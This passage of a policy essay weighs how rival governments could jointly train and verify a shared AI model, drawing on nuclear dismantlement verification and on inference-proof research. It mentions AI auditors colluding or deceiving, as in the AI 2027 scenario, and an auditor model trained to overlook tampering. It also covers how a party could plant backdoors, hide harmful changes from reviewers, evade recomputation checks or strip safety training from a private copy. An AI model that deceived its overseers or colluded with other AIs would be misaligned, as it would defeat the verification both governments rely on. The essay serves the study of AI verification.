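This works only as far as fine-tuning can override the base model, and the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them Chinese originals and others built on Chinese models. All showed some of Beijing's official framing. Developers' altered versions of DeepSeek no longer refused sensitive questions, but their answers still followed that framing. Ozerov found that some modified versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, though the original lean still appeared at times. Haslett and colleagues tested the opposite shift and found that prompting a model in Chinese, or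 telling it that it was Chinese, only slightly reduced its resemblance to Americans.

Colville and colleagues' study is qualitative, and small developers adapting a free model have far less money and data than a government would. With every checkpoint and all the original data, A and B could also continue pre-training on a different mix of text instead of relying on light fine-tuning. They would need to choose that text carefully, since the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that examples written by another model can carry a hidden preference.

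Two versions would also weaken the reassurance that a shared model was meant to provide, because each side would again be running something that the other hadn't approved. Nor would they remove a tilt that neither government objects to. If the base model were as hawkish as the ones Reynolds and colleagues tested, both versions might be hawkish too. In a crisis, A and B would then each consult a model that leaned towards escalation, and neither would have found this by checking for bias in favour of the other.

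## What if one side understands the training much better than the other?

One of the agreed settings for reinforcement learning is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If it is set too low, the model may almost always give an answer that raters only slightly preferred. Both sides can read the number, and both sign its hash. But if only A's engineers know from experience how the penalty affects the model, B has approved a setting it can't judge.

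Equal access gives equal assurance only if both sides can tell an innocent choice from a harmful one. Suppose A's engineers propose a filter that drops documents with odd punctuation, saying it makes training more stable. That may well be true, but the filter might also remove the innocent documents that contain A's trigger phrase, which would strengthen a backdoor. Or suppose they propose adding a layer to the network to save memory. B's reviewers could follow every line of the code and still not know whether an honest engineer would have written it.

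B's engineers may be less skilled in general because they have trained fewer large models. A's companies may also use unpublished techniques that even excellent engineers in B have never worked with. And A's AI assistants may be better than B's at hiding things or finding them. A training course would improve the general skill of B's engineers, but it wouldn't teach them A's unpublished techniques or give B a better AI.

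### How large is the gap?

American models were ahead in late 2026. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). The best models with public weights are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. Raschka ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Alibaba said in November that its new Qwen4-Max, whose weights it has not released, rivals the American models.

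China's lag of a few months on benchmarks is poor evidence about which side could audit the other. A model's score depends on chips as well as on how well its developers understand training, and the US restricts China's supply of chips. Chinese companies clearly have some of the skills a joint run would need. DeepSeek has used deterministic operations throughout its training, and ByteDance has traced silent errors to individual chips. But much of the published work on finding planted behaviour comes from American companies and their partners.

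A probably has more undisclosed techniques than B. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights and describe many of their methods, while Anthropic can redact details of its architecture even from reports by evaluators it invited. So A's engineers can study how B's companies train models, but B's engineers can't study A's in the same way. B may still be stronger in some areas, such as getting the most out of scarce chips, and A would then be less able to review those parts of the training.

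### What Britain and Norway built

The UK-Norway Initiative is a useful precedent because a stronger and a weaker party jointly designed an instrument that both had to trust. Britain has nuclear weapons and a laboratory that designs them, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, while Norway has neither. From 2007, scientists from the two countries studied how inspectors from a non-nuclear state could confirm that a nuclear state had dismantled a warhead.

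The inspectors can't examine the warhead, because its design is secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids passing it on. The two countries therefore developed an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a sealed container and shows only a green or a red light. Green means the declared material is inside. The device then immediately deletes its measurements.

An inspector can't rely on a device's green light without trusting the device. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a researcher points out that whoever owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green. Britain and Norway addressed this problem by designing the device together, as they explain in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). Each country then built a prototype from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors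 could ask the host to swap any module and could then take apart the one removed. The developers later wrote the software twice, once in a readable programming language and once in code close to the machine's own instructions, to see which was easier to authenticate.

Britain and Norway avoided most of the secrecy problems by leaving out secret information. Their early tests used cobalt-60, a common radioactive source, instead of plutonium. According to the UK government, this let the two teams discuss every technical problem freely. They also swapped roles in a June 2009 exercise. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state dismantling one of its last ten bombs, and Britain supplied the inspectors from "Luvania". Tests on real plutonium followed in Scotland in 2012. By then the device checked only whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold.

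In the 2009 exercise, the light turned green all four times it should have, and both teams reported high confidence. But the host had supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and the teams had only pretended to authenticate it. The inspectors could follow a sealed container from room to room, but nothing in the procedure could show that the object inside was a bomb of the declared type to begin with. The teams called this the initialisation problem.

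A and B would have the same problem with any component that only A understands. The hashes would show that nobody had altered it between the review and the end of training, but B still wouldn't know whether A had described it accurately.

Secrecy caused more trouble in December 2010, when Norwegians played the inspectors at a real Atomic Weapons Establishment site. Their British hosts, told to put security first, gave them no building plans and wouldn't discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors couldn't identify routes for smuggling material out, judge whether the seals would hold or rule out a trick with the detector. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) adds that the inspectors struggled even to decide what to inspect, because they knew too little about the wider weapons programme. B's reviewers could be in the same position if they saw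 A's finished code but none of the work that led to it.

According to Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, the visit did convince the Norwegians that the security problems their British colleagues kept raising were genuine. Whenever A refused to explain something, B would similarly have to judge whether A was protecting a real trade secret or making an excuse.

The initiative also studied how inspectors come to believe what they are told. Its researchers use "confidence" for a judgement based on evidence and "trust" for an expectation about someone's intentions. Hosts and inspectors grew friendlier as the 2009 exercise went on, and the 2015 paper warns that people can mistake trust in their partners for confidence in the process. B's engineers would be especially prone to this mistake after 100 days beside people who know more than they do and patiently answer their questions.

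Getting from the first designs to full public documentation took about nine years, and the result is a research tool that measures one ratio. Britain and Norway are also allies. In the UK-Norway Initiative's report on a 2011 workshop, delegates from other countries noted that a real inspection might be more hostile, and that the Norwegians' excellent English had helped.

Kütt and Glaser (2019) write in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no information barrier for warhead inspections has won wide acceptance, because it is so hard to show that a device has no hidden switches. Their prototype uses the 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers. It is simple by modern standards, and its designers had no reason to build in a hidden switch for cheating at warhead inspections forty years later.

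### Using only what both sides can explain

A and B could also agree on a vintage training recipe, one that uses only methods that engineers elsewhere have used for a few years and that each side can explain without the other's help. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes much the same rule for nuclear instruments. Its rule would ban "black boxes", meaning parts that one side doesn't fully understand, and would require documentation complete enough for an independent party to build a copy.

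B could test its understanding by rewriting the component from the documentation, without looking at A's code. If the two versions give the same hash after a segment of training, B at least knows everything the component did during that segment, though it may still not know the component's purpose.

Publishing a method helps because many more people can look for flaws. When the United States chose a new encryption standard between 1997 and 2000, cryptographers around the world attacked the candidates in public, and a Belgian design won. Few people suspect that standard has a backdoor, whereas the NSA's unexplained seeds for elliptic curves caused years of argument. But A could publish a subtly harmful method and propose it a month later, before outsiders had found the flaw, so it also matters how long a method has been public.

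Training without A's unpublished techniques would make the model worse or more expensive. If those techniques cut the computation needed by two-thirds, a run without them would take about 5,100 chips for 100 days instead of 1,700. Two governments could pay for that, but A could still use the techniques in its own projects.

### Waiting periods and vetoes

B won't be able to explain some changes at first. The agreement could give B 30 days to study each one and let it refuse any it still doesn't understand. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron argue that a mutual veto gives both parties' needs equal weight, because nobody will use a system that either party has rejected. But they assume that both parties want the agreement to succeed.

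B could spend the 30 days testing the change on small models. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/50,000 of the main run. B could train ten such models with the change and ten without it, using 0.04 per cent of the main run's computation, and compare their behaviour. This should reveal a general effect, such as vaguer answers about A's prisons caused by a filter. It would be much less likely to reveal a backdoor, because B wouldn't know the trigger and some backdoors work better in larger models.

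Emergencies are harder to handle. If the loss suddenly jumps, A's engineers will want to change a setting immediately. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing the run for 30 days would cost about $2.4 million with 1,700 chips and $144 million with 100,000. It would be cheaper to agree beforehand on a short list of permitted responses, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping a batch, and to make all other changes wait.

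Both sides could abuse these rules. A could hide one harmful change among hundreds of harmless ones that take time to explain, so the agreement would need to limit the number of changes. B could pretend not to understand so that A has to explain its best techniques. Even if both sides are honest, anything B can't understand is left out of the training, which limits how good the model can be.

### Choosing at random what to take apart

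B might need to know less at the time of approval if A prepares several copies of a component and B chooses which to use. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, an earlier paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes how this would work for nuclear instruments. The host presents several identical copies, and the inspectors pick one for the measurement and at least one more to take home and dismantle for as long as they like. The host doesn't know in advance which copy will go where, so it risks exposure if it tampers with any of them.

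If A tampers with one of ten network cards, and B uses one at random and dismantles the other nine, A has only a one in ten chance that B uses the bad card. To cut this to one in a hundred, B would need 100 cards. The copies also have to remain identical after the selection, which is hard to guarantee when one of them sits in the host's building. In their 2012 paper, MacArthur and his co-authors warn that random choice doesn't solve every problem and can become cumbersome and expensive if taken to extremes. They recommend small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry home, though very small ones are easy to lose track of.

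For a single piece of software there is no point in choosing between copies, since copies with the same hash are identical. But A could prepare ten different batches of post-training examples with a private method. B would choose one for the joint model and study the other nine in detail. How well this works depends on how often B recognises a tampered batch. If B's chances of recognising each one are independent, and A tampers with whatever number suits it best, the results are:

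| Chance that B recognises a tampered batch | Batches A tampers with | Chance that A succeeds unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 or 2 | 10% |
| 20% | 4 or 5 | 20% |
| 10% | 9 or 10 | 39% |
| 5% | 10 | 63% |

So random choice works well for a moderately skilled reviewer and badly for a weak one. The lower rows probably overstate how well B would do, because if B misses a trick in one batch, it will likely miss it in the other eight too.

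### Advisers and practice

B could hire outside experts, but most people who know A's unpublished techniques work for A's companies, which require them to keep those techniques secret. Academics in other countries can help with published methods. The non-governmental organisation VERTIC advised the British and Norwegian teams and served as their independent observer. But in a joint run, B's government would have to rely for its security on an adviser whom A might have bribed or employed.

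Practice would probably help more. The UK-Norway Initiative and King's College London ran six exercises for students from countries including Egypt, Russia and South Africa. A and B could hold similar exercises in which each side plants backdoors in small models and the other looks for them. This would also give B a rough figure for the first column of the table. But A would presumably save its best tricks for the real run, and it would learn from the exercises which tricks B tends to miss.

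### Can AI auditors close the gap?

B might not need years of practice if it has AI assistants, which already do well on problems that people know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

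B could therefore ask its AI auditors to measure what a change does. Whether an honest engineer would have proposed it is a matter of judgement, and AI models have done much worse on tests of judgement. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model's choices matched experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would match at least that many labels about one time in 25. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

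*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides similar evidence from a test of whether AI agents can anticipate which research a human community will go on to do. In a blinded comparison, experts judged the agents' proposals that didn't match later papers to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that the agents had failed to anticipate.

Neither test involved looking for sabotage, and an auditor might do better when there is a planted flaw to find. Still, a model that can't tell a good safety proposal from a poor one seems a weak judge of whether A's reasons for a change make sense. B couldn't fix this by asking the model repeatedly and taking the majority answer, because a model that misjudges a change once will tend to misjudge it again. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time could be asked 101 times, and the majority answer would be right 98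 per cent of the time.

B would also have to decide whose AI to use to audit the training. A's models are probably the best, but A could have trained or instructed them to overlook what A did, and if they run on A's servers, A can read B's questions. B's own models are safer but may miss what A's models can hide. The joint model can't audit its own training until the training is over, and it would then be the model under suspicion.

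A reasonable compromise is to use A's models to find problems but never to rule them out. If one of the models points to a particular document or line of code and explains what is wrong, B's staff can check the explanation. If it finds nothing, B should ignore the result. B could also ask its own models and a third country's to search, and investigate anything any of them finds.

That arrangement works only while people can follow the explanations. Consensus-1, the successor that two superintelligences design in *AI 2027*, is an extreme case because neither government's experts understand it. The difference in human skill would then hardly matter, and each side would depend on what its own AI told it. A's AI could deceive B's if B's were weaker, and two equally capable AIs might make a deal with each other, as they do in the story.

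A and B could still draw the seed together, replay the run and compare hashes, since none of that requires understanding the design. A computer could also check a mathematical proof that a new, faster program gives the same results as an old one that people can read. But nobody knows how to write "this model has no secret loyalty" as a statement that a computer could prove. If A and B want people to judge the design, they have to reject designs that people can't follow and accept a weaker successor.

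### Does closing the gap give the technology away?

A's officials could object that every remedy that helps B also teaches it how to build frontier models. Nuclear inspection raised a similar problem in the 1960s, when an American study called Field Test 34 examined how to confirm that a country was dismantling real warheads. According to Plant, the study concluded that inspectors would almost certainly have to learn something about the weapon's design.

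Commercial interests make the objection stronger. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) lists the protection of trade secrets and national industrial competitiveness among the pressures on nuclear verification talks. Domestic politics can also end an exchange that both sides' scientists value. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began working together in 1994 on storing and monitoring nuclear material, but the exchange ended in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs.

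The obvious reply is that the purpose of the settlement is to share, and A has already agreed to give B the finished model, so it would be odd to refuse to explain the filter that helped produce it. A also needs B to trust the model. If B suspects that the model has a secret loyalty, it will keep its own programme running, and A will have given up its lead without ending the race. Secrecy is also worth less to A than it seems if nearly half of the algorithmic advances would leak from the site anyway.

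This reply is convincing as long as the settlement lasts. If it collapses, A can't take back what B's engineers have learned, and B can use that knowledge to train its own model. The finished weights would be out of date within a year or so, but knowing how to train models well would stay useful for much longer. A therefore has a fair reason to explain only the techniques that the joint run uses, and to do so gradually.

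Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. A and B could also start small, with a model made entirely by old, published methods. A would reveal almost nothing, and both sides would learn how well B's reviewers and their AI assistants could follow the work. But neither government would get a model worth relying on from that first run, and both would keep building better ones alone in the meantime.

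## How would each side know that the running model is the one they trained?

Suppose A and B settle their arguments and accept the same 200-gigabyte file. Their ministries will use a service rather than the file itself. A machine will load some version of the weights, add instructions and tools, and send back answers. The weights change form several times before they reach that machine, and somebody could substitute something else at each change.

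### From the last checkpoint to a working service

A and B each hash the finished model file and sign the hash with their own secret key. The signatures show that both governments approved the file, so servers can refuse any file that lacks either signature. The two sides also need a signed list of withdrawn versions, because if they replace a faulty model, the old file's signatures remain valid and somebody could quietly put it back.

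A copy has the same hash as the original, so every machine can check its copy when loading it. Most other steps change the hash. The first converts the last checkpoint, which takes up 1.2 terabytes, into the 200-gigabyte file by dropping the optimiser's running averages and rounding each weight from four bytes to two. Operators often round further to save memory. At four bits per weight, the model shrinks to 50 gigabytes and fits on one chip, but the new hash has no visible relation to the old one.

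| Step | Does the hash of the weights still match? | What both sides need to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Yes | Nothing new |
| Dropping the averages and rounding to two bytes | No | The conversion program and the new hash |
| Converting to four bits | No | The same, plus any sample text used to tune the conversion |
| Fine-tuning | No | The data, code and seed, as for the original training |
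| Adding a system prompt or tools | Yes | Hashes of the prompt, the tools and the program that connects them |

Rounding is easy to check, because both sides can run the same conversion program and compare results. They should also test the converted model again, since compilers can activate a dormant backdoor and rounding might do the same. Fine-tuning takes more work, because it needs the same checks as the original training, though on a much smaller scale.

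The last row is the easiest to overlook. A system prompt is the standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. It could tell the model to favour one country's suppliers, and the hash of the weights would still match. For this reason, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that rivals approve both the model and the program around it (the scaffold). It also treats secret use of an approved model for forbidden work as the hardest violation to catch.

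The record that replaces the bare hash therefore describes the whole service. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines most of this description in a single commitment, which covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, tokeniser, stopping rules and the rule for choosing each token. No commitment made in advance can cover what a tool will return, such as tomorrow's version of a web page.

### Who keeps the weights

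B can check its own machines whenever it likes but can't see A's, and the joint run reassures B only if A relies on the model they trained together. A's freedom to cheat depends on who holds the weights.

In the simplest arrangement, each side holds a full copy of the model. Neither can then switch off the other's copy, and both keep the model if the agreement collapses. But A could secretly retrain its copy and tell B that A's army still runs the approved version. A could also use altered weights in a service it offers to other countries.

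A second option is to encrypt the weights and split the key. A and B each hold a random number as long as the key, and combining the two bit by bit, as they did to draw the seed, gives the key. Neither number reveals anything about the key on its own, so every new machine needs both governments' consent. But a machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, and its owner may be able to copy them from memory. The keys should therefore go only to machines in an approved state. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes such an attestation scheme, which Anthropic and Pattern Labs published in June 2025. The two companies called it a sketch of early research, and Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its confidential computing protects against. In A's own building, a split key would probably only delay A in copying the weights. B could also withhold its half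 in a crisis, which would leave A's ministries without the model at the next restart, and neither army seems likely to accept that.

The third option is to keep the weights permanently at a jointly guarded site, where both governments would send their requests. To get a private copy, A would have to smuggle the weights out. It could still collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, though the imitation would probably be worse. The site would be an obvious target in a war, and each side would have to send its secret questions to a building guarded partly by the other.

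The last two options also conflict with the best check on the training, which is to replay the run, because whoever replays it ends up with the weights. A and B could avoid this by doing every replay inside the guarded site, but B would then have to rely on the machines there instead of its own. It seems most likely that both sides will end up with full copies, and B will then have to try to find out what A does with its copy.

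### Running a sample again

The basic check is to rerun a random sample of A's recorded prompts and answers with the approved weights. It would use Cankaya's sealed room and network taps, which stop A from leaving a conversation out or rewriting it later. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world cost less than 0.01 per cent of what the site costs.

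This would be simple if a model always gave the same answer, but servers usually choose tokens partly at random, and rounding differs between machines. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, deal with both. The model gives every possible next token a score. The server adds random noise to each score, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

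total = score + temperature × noise.

If the checker knows the seed, it can generate exactly the same noise. Only the scores can then differ, and on honest machines they differ very little. The checker calculates its own totals and measures

divergence = highest total − total of the token that the server chose.

Suppose the server's totals are 2.51 for "approve" and 2.50 for "reject", so it writes "approve". The checker's chip rounds differently and gets 2.50 and 2.51, so it would have written "reject", but the divergence is only 0.01. If A had secretly made the server write "delay", which has a total of 0.50, the divergence would be 2.01. The checker averages these figures over many tokens and compares the average with the range from honest machines. It can read a finished answer in one pass, often processing three to five times as many tokens a second as it could write.

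In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a copy converted to 4-bit numbers from the original with an AUC above 0.999. This means that if each model produced one batch of answers, the converted model's batch would have the higher divergence more than 999 times in 1,000. A variant that also records compressed fingerprints of the model's activations needed only two tokens. Fingerprints alone aren't enough, because A could write an answer by hand, run it through the approved model and record valid fingerprints.

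The method is worse at detecting small changes when results vary between honest machines. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and two types of Nvidia chip, the researchers found it hard to detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. If A serves the model on American chips and B checks it on Chinese ones, honest results may vary even more.

That matters because A could retrain the model on one narrow subject instead of using a crude substitute, and the new answers on everything else might stay within the tolerance. Exact comparison would be much better at catching this, since retraining normally changes weights that the model uses for every token. If A's servers recorded a hash of the scores as well as the tokens, and the checker reproduced the scores bit for bit, almost any retraining would be detectable on almost any prompt. Karvonen and colleagues agree that exact checks work when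 both sides fix the chip and software, but expect statistical checks to remain necessary where servers differ.

A shouldn't choose the seeds either. It could try thousands until one made the approved model give the answer A wanted, and that answer would still pass the recomputation. The two sides could instead derive each seed from the request and a number they drew together.

Sampling has the same limit here as in training. If B reruns one answer in a thousand, it has only a 10 per cent chance of checking at least one of 100 altered answers. That rate is enough to show that A isn't running a different model throughout a ministry, but it is unlikely to catch a single altered answer on an important day.

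Not every mismatch would be A's doing. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies serving Moonshot's Kimi K2 matched only 61 to 72 per cent of a reference version's tool-calling behaviour. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that suppressed the most likely tokens for weeks before anyone noticed.

### Two pilots without published results

Engineers have begun building the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects as they stood after July 2026, when leading figures from the main AI companies asked the US government to support such tools. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory. It hopes to verify, among other claims, that a set of machines serves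 one specific model that has passed agreed tests, which is close to what B wants to know about A.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers in a research cluster with monitoring equipment for a government-funded red team to attack. The red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This project is probably more useful to A and B than DiFR, because DiFR's figures come from software changes that the researchers chose themselves, not from an opponent trying to get past the monitors.

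Amodo gives no detection rates for either project. Both are small compared with a government's data centres, and neither involves a rival state.

### Proving an answer instead of repeating it

Song points out that recomputation works only for a checker who has the weights, the full prompt and the seed. A and B both have the weights, but A may not want to share its ministries' prompts, even inside a sealed room. A third country, C, may not have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof could help in both cases.

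These proofs got much faster in the autumn of 2026. In September, Lim and Yong needed about 14 hours for one inference with their 70-billion-parameter Llama model, limited to eight tokens of text. Nearly all of that time was spent running a whole-number version of the model on ordinary processors, one operation at a time.

FlashProve followed six weeks later, presented in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that it proves about 110 tokens a second for a 400-billion-parameter model on a single H100. That takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and an ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,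 its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a one-time commitment to the weights takes another 39 minutes and serves about 16 million requests. Pogorelec adds that the developers don't promise that their paper, their computer-checked protocol and the code that runs all match.

At 95 times the normal chip time, proving one answer in 10,000 would add about 1 per cent to A's running costs, so the proofs' limited coverage is now a bigger problem than cost. *Sable* (Solberg 2026), which presents a competing system, says that FlashProve by default checks a single token, the most likely one after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens, and doesn't check random choices at all.

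Sable covers every token of a reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one chip, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. It isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. That wouldn't bother A and B, since both own the weights, but the proofs can also expose prompts, and A's ministries would strongly object to that.

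Both systems produce proofs about a whole-number version of the model. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. A and B would have to treat the whole-number version as the real product, so they would need to convert the model together, test the result and then serve only that version.

Song's design avoids this by checking samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. But at its default settings, a cheat could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Cutting that to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The default may be reasonable for a customer worried about getting a cheaper model than the one he paid for, but it is far too loose for B, which worries about a changed sentence in a military assessment. Song has run full proofs only on small models, and a proof for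 one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

### A copy that nobody is watching

Recomputation and proofs both begin with a record of what a known machine did. If A runs a private copy on machines that B doesn't know about, there is no record, and every check at the declared sites still passes.

The private copy needs little equipment, and the 4-bit version runs on one chip. Retraining needs more. Training on 10 billion tokens of new text (a thousandth of the original data) would take 6 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate, which four servers with eight chips each could do in less than six days. The servers would use roughly 40 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply, so inspectors looking for a secret data centre would have little chance of finding them.

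To run the altered model throughout its government and army, A would need thousands of chips on machines that B can't check. B's monitoring might detect a secret network of that size. But many harmful uses need far fewer chips. A could remove the safety training from a private copy and have it search for weaknesses in B's power grid, while A's ministries kept using the approved model as agreed.
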